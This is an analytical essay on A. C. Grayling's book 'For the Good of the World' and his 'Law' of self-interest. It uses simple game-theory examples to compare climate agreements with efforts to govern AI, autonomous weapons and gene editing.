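# A. C. Grayling's "For the Good of the World": the case for global agreement on climate, technology and rights

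## The book and its central argument

*For the Good of the World* (2022) is a short work of political philosophy by A. C. Grayling about whether humanity can agree on how to handle three problems: climate change, dangerous technology, and the lack of justice and rights in much of the world. Grayling, a British philosopher born in 1949 in what is now Zambia, taught at Birkbeck, University of London, until 2011 and then founded the New College of the Humanities. The college is now Northeastern University London, and Grayling is its principal, according to the Sydney Writers' Festival's *A.C. Grayling*. He has written about thirty books, many of them for general readers.

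Oneworld published the hardback in February 2022 with a question for a subtitle: *Is Global Agreement on Global Challenges Possible?* In June a magazine review, Moore (2022), in *For the Good of the World by A C Grayling*, listed the book with a different one, *Is a Universal Ethics Possible?* Later editions have *Why Our Planet's Crises Need Global Agreement Now*. That last subtitle is the least helpful guide to the contents. Few readers will doubt that the world needs agreement; the hard part for Grayling is to show that it could happen. He put the doubt more sharply to a Melbourne audience that September, in a lecture on the same problems that The Wheeler Centre's *A.C. Grayling* lists with the subtitle *Can We Get the Whole World to Agree on Any of Them?*

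The book has an introduction and five chapters. Chapter 1, on global warming, takes up thirty-eight pages, according to Heath's chapter-by-chapter review, *For the Good of the World by A. C. Grayling*. Chapter 2 covers technology. In chapter 3, on justice and rights, Grayling discusses rival theories of justice (John Rawls's justice as fairness, Robert Nozick's libertarian view), then poverty and, at length, the position of women. Chapter 4 is about moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on a culture or outlook, so that no standard binds everyone. In chapter 5, a short one called "The Solution", Grayling proposes better democracy.

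The book discusses AI in one of its five chapters, alongside brain-chip interfaces, social media and autonomous weapons, as one of several technologies that have developed faster than public discussion of them. Grayling went further in a January 2022 radio interview, RNZ's *A.C. Grayling* (2022), where he described a system that redesigns itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then, in the worst case, gets rid of people. He called this prospect controversial, and his case for global agreement does not depend on it.

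### Three challenges

In *Grayling's Law*, an essay he wrote while the book was in progress, Grayling suggested that climate change may be the most tractable of the three challenges, because people already know how to slow warming and adapt to it but are unwilling to share the cost. He does not ask for lower living standards. In *How to make a better world*, a 2022 lecture on the book for the UNSW Centre for Ideas in Sydney, he pointed out that people who escape poverty consume more, and that nobody should tell them to stop. The change therefore has to come in how the world produces things and in what it consumes.

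Grayling regards technology as mostly a boon. In the essay he calls much of the anxiety about AI a misplaced reaction to what is merely unfamiliar. The real dangers he lists there range from lost privacy to the undermining of democratic institutions, and include genetic enhancement that only the rich could afford. Under justice he groups sexuality, gender, religion, the after-effects of slavery and genocide, and economic inequality, which he admits looks like a miscellany.

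Grayling groups these problems because he thinks nobody can deal with them alone. In the UNSW Centre for Ideas lecture, he said that no person, city or state could meet the climate challenge by itself. He also said that a country that stays out of the race for new weapons puts itself at a serious disadvantage. In his view, no single government can bring the big multinational corporations under control either.

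This reasoning fits climate and technology better than it fits justice. A state can do a great deal about injustice at home without other countries' agreement, so some other reason is needed to include justice on the list. Bangladesh, one of the book's examples, raised living conditions through girls' education, small business loans and population control, according to Heath's summary, and all of these are largely matters of national policy.

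Grayling calls justice the least urgent of the three challenges, after climate and technology, but also the most intractable. He argues that the problem of justice is the hidden source of failure on the other two. Solving a more urgent problem can depend on solving a less urgent one. Religious hostility and the legacy of slavery will not flood a coastal city, but they set nations and cultures against each other, and nations that distrust each other compete. A nation in an economic or military race will not make the sacrifices that a serious climate or weapons treaty demands.

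Grayling gave a different explanation in his UNSW Centre for Ideas lecture. He said that most people on the planet have no effective voice, so their worries never reach the governments that could act. Even elected governments, he said, focus on their donors and the next election. He wants shared values to overcome divisions between nations and better democracy to stop governments ignoring their own citizens, and he treats these as separate steps in his argument.

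Grayling makes everything else depend on justice, and this has a drawback. If the most intractable problem must be solved first, solving the most urgent one will be delayed.

### What stands in the way

Governments have signed many treaties, but one difficulty is national sovereignty, a state's right to decide its own affairs, which means that no treaty binds a state without its consent. Grayling accepts this limit. He told the UNSW Centre for Ideas audience that, unlike Bertrand Russell, he does not believe in world government; he wants world unity on the few issues that matter most. Agreement therefore has to be voluntary, and a large state that refuses can undermine it for the others.

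Another difficulty is short-termism, which means giving near gains, such as winning the next election or making a profit this year, more weight than larger later harms. It can stop a government from acting even when its own people would later suffer all of the harm.

Another problem is that of collective action, in which each party does best by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. As an invented example, suppose there are ten states, and each state that cuts emissions loses 3 units but brings a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten, itself included. If all ten cut, each loses 3 and receives 10, a gain of 7. But whatever the others do, a state's own cut leaves it 2 units worse off, because it loses 3 and gets back only 1. So every state holds back, and none gains anything.

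Grayling (2021) described a similar problem in *A Climate of Change*. States are slow to end fossil-fuel use, he wrote, because they are afraid of falling behind other states. His version is a little easier to solve than the ten-state example, in which a state still gains by cheating when the other nine have kept their word. A state that fears only falling behind has nothing to fear once its rivals act too, and Grayling says that under an international agreement no economy would suffer a relative disadvantage.

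The same difference matters for AI. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, which does not mention Grayling, says that calls for a pause in AI development face a difficult collective action problem. He reports on a working group that studied a milder case, in which world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that someone would detect cheating in reasonable time. Those leaders need reassurance, whereas leaders in the ten-state example need a penalty for cheating or some reason to care about the other nine states.

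### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the argument that runs through the book, the essays and the lecture has five premises.

1. The harms cross borders. In the worst case that Grayling describes in the book's first chapter, warming of four degrees by 2100 sends hundreds of millions of refugees into other people's territory. The premise holds if what one state does, or fails to do, causes serious damage in others.
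2. No state can prevent these harms alone. To support a *global* agreement, this has to be true of small groups of states as well; otherwise a deal among the twenty biggest polluters might be enough.
3. Self-interest and ideology block joint action. These are the two highest barriers in the essay, where Grayling sums up the first in Grayling's Law: anything that can be done will be done if those able to do it stand to profit or gain an advantage. The premise needs these two barriers to do most of the blocking, rather than, say, honest disagreement about what would work.
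4. Shared values could overcome both. For this to hold, people of different cultures must have enough values in common, and those values must move them strongly enough to outweigh national advantage.
5. Real democracy would give those values political force. Macwhirter, in *For the Good of the World*, a critical review in the Glasgow *Herald*, quotes the final chapter's claim that "genuine and effective democracy is the real key". The premise needs well-informed voters who will accept costs for the sake of people abroad, and governments that then do as the voters wish.

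Grayling concludes that global agreement is possible and that humanity should seek it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, that shared values could overcome self-interest and ideology. In the essay, Grayling's evidence for common ground is a scene from the *Iliad* in which Achilles grieves for his dead friend Patroclus, a grief readers still recognise after 3,000 years. But Achilles responds to that grief by going back to war, and two peoples can understand each other's mourning and still fight.

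The values that states share must also include some regard for outsiders. The ten states in the example above have identical values, but each cares only about itself. When one of them cuts its emissions, it loses 2 units and the other nine gain 1 each, so the cut is worth making if the state counts a gain to another as more than two-ninths of a gain to itself. On these numbers, partial concern for others would be enough. Grayling asks for more. In the UNSW Centre for Ideas lecture, he wanted governments to subordinate national interests to the general good of humanity.

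The fourth and fifth premises also describe only what *could* or *would* happen under conditions that do not yet exist, so the agreement they support is possible only in a rather weak sense. Grayling said in the lecture that the democratic route is possible but unlikely, and admitted that it sounds like eating a sandwich in a bus that is going over a cliff. He cited wartime Britain, with its government of national unity, as evidence that people can cooperate. The chair, Ann Mossop, observed that successful efforts of that kind have very often been directed against other people, and he had no example of a whole world uniting without an enemy. In *For the Good of the World*, a review in Irish Tech News, the reviewer read the last chapter twice and could not find specific grounds for optimism.

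The five premises do not establish the second half of the conclusion, that humanity should seek agreement, because agreement might be possible but not worth the effort of seeking it. Grayling supports this half with an argument about stakes. In the book's first chapter he holds that when a catastrophic outcome is merely possible, the rational course is to plan for it and try to prevent it. In the lecture he said that great changes will come in this century or the next whatever anyone does, either because people choose them or because natural disasters force them. On that reasoning, even a small chance of agreement justifies a large effort. The effort would not be justified if agreement were impossible, and the best reason to fear that it might be is Grayling's own law of self-interest, which he calls "a pretty iron law" but also wants people to break.

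## Grayling's Law: self-interest as the obstacle to agreement

Grayling published his essay on the Law in March 2021, eleven months before the book came out. "Anything that CAN be done WILL be done", he wrote, "if it brings advantage or profit to those who can do it". The corollary is that something possible "will NOT be done if it brings costs, economic or otherwise" to the people able to stop it. Heath quotes both statements from the book in the same words.

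The first half of his law leads Grayling to expect that public or private bodies will develop autonomous weapons, genetic engineering of foetuses and technologies that reduce civil liberties, some for profit and others because they are afraid to fall behind. He expects the corollary to hold back efforts to control climate change, eradicate tropical diseases in poor regions, and adopt forms of democracy that would keep power away from narrow interests.

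Grayling often uses gene editing as an example. In his UNSW Centre for Ideas lecture, he imagined parents ordering blue-eyed geniuses who are six foot five and can run 100 metres in five seconds. If governments outlaw this, he said, rich people or bad people will do it anyway because they can get access to the technology. He illustrates the corollary with Donald Trump's withdrawal of the US from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Trump had campaigned with a sign reading "Trump digs coal", and the coal industry supported him.

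Leaving the agreement suited Trump, who had the power to do it, but Grayling does not argue that it was good for the US. So a treaty can benefit a country and still fail because it goes against the interests of that country's leader.

The corollary does not follow from the first half of the Law, and the two can conflict. When a state builds a new weapon, it gains and its rivals lose. If the rivals can stop the work, the first half implies that the state will get its weapon and the corollary implies that it won't, so the Law doesn't predict the outcome. Grayling's 2017 Prospect article *The new ethics of war* mentions reported American cyberattacks on the nuclear systems of Iran and North Korea, which are contests of this kind.

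Grayling calls self-interest rational when it is in proportion to other concerns and governed by principle. He calls it short-termism, greed or, at worst, crime when people pursue a near-term gain knowing that it will probably harm others.

### Sovereignty, rivalry and short-termism

Because of national sovereignty, a government considering giving up a technology has to allow for others keeping it, since it will fall behind if it abstains alone. Sovereignty also affects the content of treaties, since states often consent only if the wording is vague. Grayling calls the compromises in space law an "expediency timebomb", according to a 2026 Law Gazette article on the latest edition of his book *Who Owns the Moon?*. They will hold only until a powerful actor has both the means and an urgent need to ignore them. China, the one country racing the US to build a lunar base, has not signed the Artemis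 Accords, the American-led principles for using the Moon's resources.

Grayling was more positive about states in RNZ's *AC Grayling* (2024), an interview about the Moon book. He said that they generally keep their treaties, and that private actors who want money, power and fame are much less rational. If so, the Law is a bigger problem with mining companies and fertility clinics than with governments.

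Rivalry can arise without greed. Skidelsky (2025), in *Speech on the Book Launch of David Howell’s The Coming Anarchy*, describes the reasoning that if we, the good guys, slow down, then they, the bad guys, will develop weapons able to destroy us. Both sides can reason like this, because each takes itself to be the good one. Grayling thinks that without a worldwide agreement the pressure not to fall behind will be irresistible. His figures for the size of the race are unreliable, though, because he put investment in autonomous weapons at hundreds of billions of dollars in the essay and at hundreds of millions in the lecture.

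Short-termism operates within individual countries. In the discussion after the lecture, Grayling considered why governments are slow to act on climate when large majorities tell pollsters they want action. He again blamed donors and the next election. Those donors include big companies, and the ones that sell fossil fuels gain from every year of delay because their margins stay high. A serious treaty would also impose costs before the next election, while most of its benefits would come long after.

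### Two states and a weapon

An invented example, not Grayling's, shows how rivalry can keep two states from the peace they would both prefer. Each state chooses whether to build a new weapon. The numbers show how good each outcome is, first for state A and then for state B.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. Building is better for A either way, and the same goes for B. So both build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining.

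If inspectors catch a lone builder with probability *p*, and detection lowers its payoff by 2, its expected payoff is 4 − 2*p*, which is less than 3 when *p* is above one half. A then does better to refrain if B refrains. But if B builds, A still gets 2 by building and only 1 by refraining. Inspection therefore makes an agreement stable but doesn't guarantee one, because neither state gains by changing course alone, whether both refrain or both build.

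Which of the two happens depends on trust. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B refraining. Refraining then gives A 1 + 2*q* on average, and building gives it 2 + 2*q* − 2*pq*, so A should refrain when *q* is greater than 1/(2*p*). If the inspectors catch three out of four lone builders, A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will refrain. Even with perfect inspectors, A has to be more than half sure. The leaders in Weinberg's milder case, who would pause AI development if they trusted others to pause, have the same problem.

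The penalty falls only on a lone builder because a state that is building the weapon itself is unlikely to punish its rival for doing so. An outside authority could punish both. If both states built, each would then expect 2 − 2*p*, which is less than 1 when *p* is above one half, and refraining would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But such an authority would be close to the world government that Grayling rejects. For companies, he mentions a partial substitute in French and German courts, which can prosecute a firm for corruption in Angola if it also has a presence in their country.

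Repeated dealings can partly replace inspections. Suppose the two states face the choice every year, see what the other did, and respond to any cheating by building from then on. A state that cheats gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). Neither state gains by cheating as long as each year matters to it at least half as much as the year before. A government that cares about little beyond the next election may value the future less than that, so short-termism makes rivalry worse.

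### Ideology

Grayling's second barrier is ideology, by which he means political, social, moral and religious ways of thinking that govern whole populations or influential groups. His prime example is a faith that dominates a society. His extreme examples are the treatment of people in Xinjiang and Tibet and of the Rohingya in Myanmar. He thinks that ideological conflicts have divided people at least as much as competition for wealth and power has, and that ideology and the hunger for power usually reinforce each other. He told RNZ in 2022 that people often cling to nationalism or religious ideology out of fear and ignorance of the unfamiliar.

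The two states in the example have no ideology and care only about their own results. A hostile state can turn down a treaty that would make it better off, because the treaty would also help its enemy. Suppose A is hostile to B and counts every unit B receives as a loss of *k* units to itself. When both refrain, A's result is worth 3 − 3*k*, and building alone is worth 4 − 2*p* − *k*. For A to prefer refraining, the inspectors must catch a lone builder with probability above ½ + *k*. If *k* is a quarter, they must succeed more than three times in four. If *k* is a half, even certain detection gives A no reason to prefer refraining.

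A government may refuse to give women equal rights for ideological reasons without wishing any other country harm, and inspectors are no help in such a case.

### Older versions of the idea

In the tragedy of the commons, herders share a pasture. Each gets the whole profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage, so they all add cows and ruin the grass. Grayling applies the phrase to mining in space. The two-state example, before the inspectors arrive, is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-party model of a collective action problem. In both situations, those who do the damage also suffer from it, so an enforceable agreement would benefit them all.

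The Law also covers parents who pay for a cleverer child, even though they may have no rival pushing them and may never regret it. A ban would leave them worse off in their own judgment, so assuring them that other families were obeying it would not help. Someone would have to stop them or pay them to comply.

The Law is also close to an older idea, the technological imperative. Daniel Chandler's guide to technological determinism at Aberystwyth University defines it as the doctrine that if a technology makes something possible, people ought to do it, must do it or in time inevitably will. Chandler quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote with some alarm that "technological possibilities are irresistible to man". Writers often connect the idea with Dennis Gabor, the physicist who won the 1971 Nobel Prize for holography, though the encyclopedia entry *Dennis Gabor* says he was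 suspicious of assumptions that technological progress is inevitable. The New York Review of Books quotes his phrase "compulsive innovation" from a survey of the harms of technological development.

Grayling adds the condition that people will do what they can do only if it brings an advantage to someone able to do it. This protects him from Chandler's main objection, that people often reject feasible technologies or leave them undeveloped. Chandler's example is the lack of commitment to alternative energy, which the corollary predicts if switching would disadvantage those with the power to block it.

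The historian Melvin Kranzberg discussed the view that a new invention opens a door but compels nobody to enter. He replied that an open door is still an invitation, and asked who decides which doors to open. Grayling would answer that the decision belongs to whoever stands to profit. Kranzberg was more cautious and thought that historians might never agree on an answer.

### Bans that held

Governments have successfully banned profitable products, which the corollary to Grayling's Law, read literally, rules out. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later agreed to phase them out. CFCs made money, and the industry had resisted controls for years. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol, and CFC production has almost ended.

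A defender of the Law can reply that giving up CFCs was cheap. Chemical companies could make substitutes, and the American government estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the US far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, so joining was in most governments' interest. Even so, someone cheated, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

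The same defence works for blinding lasers. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. They gave up rather little, because such weapons were not yet standard equipment anywhere, and armies kept their laser range finders and could still develop lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

In Prospect, Grayling accepted that earlier bans on chemical weapons and on the spread of nuclear weapons had been "partial successes", but he concluded that in general "belligerent technology cannot be contained". He thought it would be better to work on reducing war itself than to draw up rules "against all experience".

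The record is more mixed than that. The first ban on his list, from 1868, covered bullets that burst inside the victim. Russia proposed it after its own army had developed such a bullet, which was little better than an ordinary one at putting a soldier out of action. The Hague Conference of 1899 outlawed bombing from the air, but only for five years, and in 1911 an Italian airman threw grenades onto Ottoman troops. Less than forty years later, as Grayling notes, the British and Americans were dropping hundreds of tons of explosives on German and Japanese civilians every night. Bombing was far too useful to give up. Both cases fit the Law well.

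Chemical weapons fit the Law less well. States outlawed their use in 1925, and Italy, Iraq and Syria were among those that used them later. But the US and Russia eventually destroyed their huge declared stockpiles, which cost the US tens of billions of dollars. Generals may have had little use for the gas, but if the corollary held, a government would not have spent that much to destroy it. Nuclear weapons have also spread less than the Law would suggest. Nine states have them, and many more could have built them. Some of those other states are protected by an ally's weapons, which makes restraint easier, but South Africa built its own bombs and then dismantled them.

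Grayling's Law becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders explain restraint by deciding afterwards that whatever states gave up can't have been worth much to them. To test the Law, the advantage has to be estimated before governments decide. In the 1980s that would have meant looking at CFC sales and the cost of substitutes. By this test, the Law fits aerial bombing well and the chemical stockpiles badly, with Montreal somewhere in between.

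### Agreement despite the Law

Two claims in Grayling's essay are in tension. He writes that new weapons and gene editing will come "despite every effort to prevent or outlaw them", but a few paragraphs later he says that a worldwide agreement is necessary to guard against the misuse of technology. If every effort fails, the agreement will fail too.

Grayling may mean every effort short of a worldwide agreement. That would fit his claim that arms races are irresistible *without* such an agreement, and it fits the two-state example, where building is the best choice only until inspection changes the payoffs. But it does not fit what he said about gene editing in his 2024 interview with RNZ, that people with the money and the capacity would edit foetuses even if the whole world community had outlawed it.

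On a more modest reading, agreement reduces misuse without ending it. Grayling came close to this in the same interview when he called for rules in space to "manage" what is coming, then corrected the word to "mitigate". Laws against murder are worth having even though people still commit murder. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. His case fits the Law, but one man working in secret is a much smaller problem than an open industry would be. The argument is weaker for weapons, because a single state with a secret arsenal may be enough to restart an arms race.

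Reviewers have found a more hopeful message in the book. Moore takes Grayling to suggest that states can cooperate if all of them see the benefits, and Heath concludes that cooperation is in everyone's self-interest. If they are right, governments only have to make cooperation beneficial, as they did with CFCs, and nobody has to break the Law. Grayling asks for something harder when he writes in the essay that a shared response "will require breaking Grayling's Law", and he looks to better democracy to do it.

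### A law or a tendency

The evidence supports Grayling's Law only as a strong tendency. Somebody will probably go ahead with a technology if it brings a large advantage, many people are able to develop it, and cheating is hard to detect. A "pretty iron law" that people must break is unlike a law of physics, which nobody can break. By 2024 Grayling was calling it the law that "seems to govern". He needs the weaker version himself, because he argues that global agreement on dangerous technology is possible, and it would be impossible if the Law had no exceptions.

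There is also a practical reason not to overstate Grayling's Law. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) objects to talk of AI as a new thing that acts on people and expects them to obey, because such talk conflicts with the idea that people govern themselves. Believing that self-interest always prevails could do more direct harm. In the two-state example, a government refrains from building the weapon only if it is confident enough that its rival will refrain too. A government that believes the Law has no exceptions cannot have that confidence, so it builds the weapon, which gives its rival good reason to do the same.

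## Climate change as a parallel for governing AI

In the book's first chapter, Grayling argues that people should discuss global warming in terms of the worst it might do, because the worst case shows how much effort prevention or adaptation would take. He writes that rising seas could displace as many as 20 million people in Bangladesh by 2050. He also cites UN predictions of 200 million climate refugees worldwide on optimistic assumptions and a billion if the worst fears come true. With so much at stake, he calls preparing for the worst "the rational strategy" even though none of this is certain. He adds that people who plan for the worst will cope better with the milder damage that is already on its way.

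How much to spend on preventing a disaster depends on how far the precaution lowers its probability, as well as on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units and a precaution lowers its probability from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. The precaution saves 20 units on average, so it is worth buying only if it costs less than that. Climate scientists can put rough probabilities on different amounts of warming. Nobody can do that with much confidence for an AI disaster, so Grayling's reasoning supports taking precautions against one but gives little help in choosing between a cheap precaution and a ruinously expensive one.

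Grayling considers the worst case for humanity, but a government that plans for its own worst case may start the arms race he fears. In the two-state example, a state that refrains from building the weapon may get only 1, while one that builds gets at least 2, even if inspectors are certain to catch a lone builder. A government that looks only at the worst outcome will therefore build. Emissions cause less trouble of this kind because no government fears that a neighbour will conquer it by emitting more.

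### Kyoto, Paris and the emissions record

Grayling argues that climate summits fall short because global emissions rose faster in the decade after governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 than in the decade before. This is a poor test of Kyoto because the treaty's limits applied only from 2008, after that decade had ended, and only to richer countries. China had no target, and the US never ratified the treaty. The figures show how slowly governments moved, which is part of his complaint, but they can't show that binding limits fail.

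The Paris Agreement of 2015 looks good by the same test. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an article on the latest emissions report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, and by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. Cheap solar power and the pandemic probably account for some of the slowdown. UNEP thinks policy has also helped, and in its summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), it cites evidence that climate policies have real effects on emissions.

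Slower growth is not enough, however. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about the same as in 2024. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5 degrees, the more ambitious Paris goal, unavoidable. To keep the peak to 1.7 or 1.8 degrees, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges, if all kept, would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that those pledges put the world on course for 2.6 degrees of warming this century. The policies now in force would lead to 2.8 degrees by 2100. Both figures are well below the four degrees in Grayling's worst case. Warming would also be slower than he suggested in his 2022 talk for the UNSW Centre for Ideas, where he spoke of nearly three degrees by mid-century.

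The US left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had estimated that this would add about 0.1 degrees of warming. Carbon Brief's article on the report, *UNEP*, adds that lower emissions elsewhere will probably outweigh the American policy reversals in the coming years. Grayling called Trump's first withdrawal a good example of the corollary to Grayling's Law, and the second is one too, but the agreement has survived the loss of its richest member.

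### Profiling and autonomous weapons

The dangers Grayling associates with AI are mostly things people might do with it. In the lecture he said that people get free email and messaging services in exchange for their personal data, which the platforms sell to advertisers and political parties. The buyers sort people into groups with similar profiles and send each group its own messages. Other people may never see those messages, so nobody can contradict them.

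Grayling's example is a bad one. Macwhirter objects that he uncritically repeats newspaper reports that the data firm Cambridge Analytica was instrumental in the Brexit vote. Elizabeth Denham, then Britain's Information Commissioner, investigated for three years and found no evidence to change her earlier view that the firm was not involved in the referendum campaign. She reported this in October 2020, more than a year before the book came out. Macwhirter accepts that manipulation with big data is a danger, and the official Leave campaign did pay a different company, AggregateIQ, to target adverts on Facebook. But nobody has shown that the adverts decided the result. The harm from political profiling is still largely conjecture, unlike the harm from climate change, which scientists can measure.

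Grayling's case is stronger on weapons. He sorts them by the human's role, as he had in Prospect in 2017. With a human *in* the loop, a person operates the weapon, as when pilots in Nevada fly armed drones over Afghanistan. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon finds and fires at targets by itself, but someone watches and can override it. Many warships carry a gun of this type to shoot down incoming missiles. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody operates or supervises the weapon once it is running, which makes it a lethal autonomous weapon.

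An autonomous weapon would have to judge, in smoke and confusion, whether a man stumbling towards it with raised hands is surrendering or about to throw a grenade. In Prospect, Grayling doubted that programmers could give a machine the compassion he thinks such judgments need. He also asked who would answer for a mistake: the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the government. He argued that if nobody would, soldiers lose one of the restraints on what they do in war.

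In the lecture, Grayling called the technology problem "equivalent in some respects" to the climate challenge, "because of the potential destructiveness of human lives, human societies". He also said that the Law obstructs agreement on both. He did not take the comparison further, and the two problems differ a good deal in other respects.

### Testing the parallel

Fossil fuel companies gain when governments delay action on climate, but companies that sell solar panels and wind turbines lose, and they lobby too. Delay in regulating AI benefits developers, their investors and ordinary users, who get useful products sooner. Some auditors and safety researchers would find more work if governments restrained AI, but no industry nearly as large as renewable energy supports restraint.

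AI is easier to govern than climate change in one respect, because fewer parties are involved. Almost everyone on Earth causes some emissions, while only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, can build the most advanced AI systems. When fewer parties share the benefit of restraint, each can gain enough to act without an agreement. In the ten-state example, a state that cuts its emissions loses 3 units and gets back only 1 of the 10 units of benefit. If only two states shared those 10 units equally, each would get back 5, more than the 3 it lost, and would cut its emissions without a treaty.

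A single holdout can do more harm to an agreement on AI than to one on climate. Warming depends on total emissions, so when one country leaves a climate agreement, the other countries' cuts still help. But a ban on autonomous weapons may collapse if one major power keeps them.

Breaches of a climate agreement are fairly easy to measure. UNEP's yearly total is too uncertain to show whether emissions rose or fell in 2025, but no country can hide a large change for long. The US government asked UNEP to remove its data from the 2025 report. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, called the request "obviously impossible" because there is only one planet, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. By contrast, a breach of a ban on autonomous weapons could be invisible, because the same drone may or may not need a human's approval before it fires, depending on its software.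 An inspector who examines it in peacetime can't tell which version it will run in a war.

Training a very large AI system is harder to conceal, because it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, a podcast interview with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Greenberg (2026) raises chip tracking, limits on training and inspections as possible ways to enforce a deal between the US and China. For this kind of AI, the inspectors in the two-state example might well catch more than half of all cheats, the minimum required.

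The dangers also grow at different speeds. Eco-Business reports that five more years of emissions at the current level would add about 0.1 degrees to peak warming. That is serious and largely irreversible but predictable, and a treaty signed in 2030 would address much the same problem as one signed in 2025. Technology develops less steadily. In 2017 Grayling cited expert opinion that lethal autonomous weapons could be in operation before mid-century, and diplomats are already alarmed about their use in several wars.

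Heath summarises the book as saying that each new stage of technology takes half as long to reach as the last and can do twice as much. That can't be literally true for long. If the first stage took four years, the second two and the third one, an unlimited number of stages would be over within eight years. But much slower progress could still make a treaty obsolete before it takes effect.

### Costly action and profitable restraint

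Grayling blames the spread of AI weapons on his Law and the lack of climate action on its corollary. So restraining AI requires people to forgo profit, while climate policy requires them to act at a financial cost.

Each problem can also be described the other way round, since burning coal is profitable and giving up a weapon is costly. The problems differ mainly in their substitutes. A solar power station produces the same electricity as a coal one, and once it is cheaper, the first half of the Law helps the climate, because people will build solar plants to make money. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts since 2015. Governments can speed this up with subsidies and research, without having to trust one another.

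There is no such substitute for being ahead of a rival. A general who wants a military advantage won't be satisfied with a safer weapon that doesn't provide one. The climate remedy of offering a substitute could work where the danger from AI comes from carelessness, because a safer system might sell just as well as a dangerous one. But if the danger comes from the power that people are trying to acquire, governments are left with inspection and penalties.

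Heath expects agreement on the technologies the book discusses to be so hard to reach that it will make the climate accord "look like an international love fest". That seems right for weapons.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. By the middle of the treaty's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban. The US, Russia and Israel opposed it. Le Poidevin (2026) had already reported American and Russian opposition at the expert talks in September, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

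The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that members argued for hours over a few words, and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The members agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference's president told reporters that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The agreement leaves open whether any new rules will be binding.

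This fits Grayling's Law closely. The states that object to a ban are those with the most to gain from the weapons, while many of its supporters would give up little. The voting rule also matters, because under consensus a few states can stop the rest from adopting anything. Some observers want the supporters to draft a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Most countries joined that treaty, but the US, Russia and China did not. Judging by landmines, such a treaty can make a weapon disreputable and rarer while leaving the biggest armies free to use it.

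### A climate panel for AI

The UN has also borrowed an institution from climate policy. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it approved its forty members over American objections. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies and others can discuss AI there, but the dialogue can't make binding decisions.

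The obvious model for the AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Both bodies are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments belong to the IPCC and approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This is slow, and a full round of reports takes six or seven years, but a government can hardly dismiss findings that its own delegates accepted. The AI panel's members serve as individuals and report every year, which suits a fast-moving subject better, but no government has to endorse their reports.

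The panel is not allowed to deal with military uses of AI, so it can't advise on autonomous weapons, the example that worries Grayling most. It also has less access to evidence than climate scientists, who can measure the air without asking an oil company. Much of the evidence about the most advanced AI systems belongs to the companies that build them.

Even a panel as authoritative as the IPCC would solve only part of Grayling's problem. He complains that governments behave as if they were blind to the IPCC's careful analyses. Over half of all human greenhouse gas emissions, he writes, came after 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report. Good evidence is much less help to governments that know what to do but would rather not pay for it than to those that want to act but don't know how.

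### Companies that ask for limits

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

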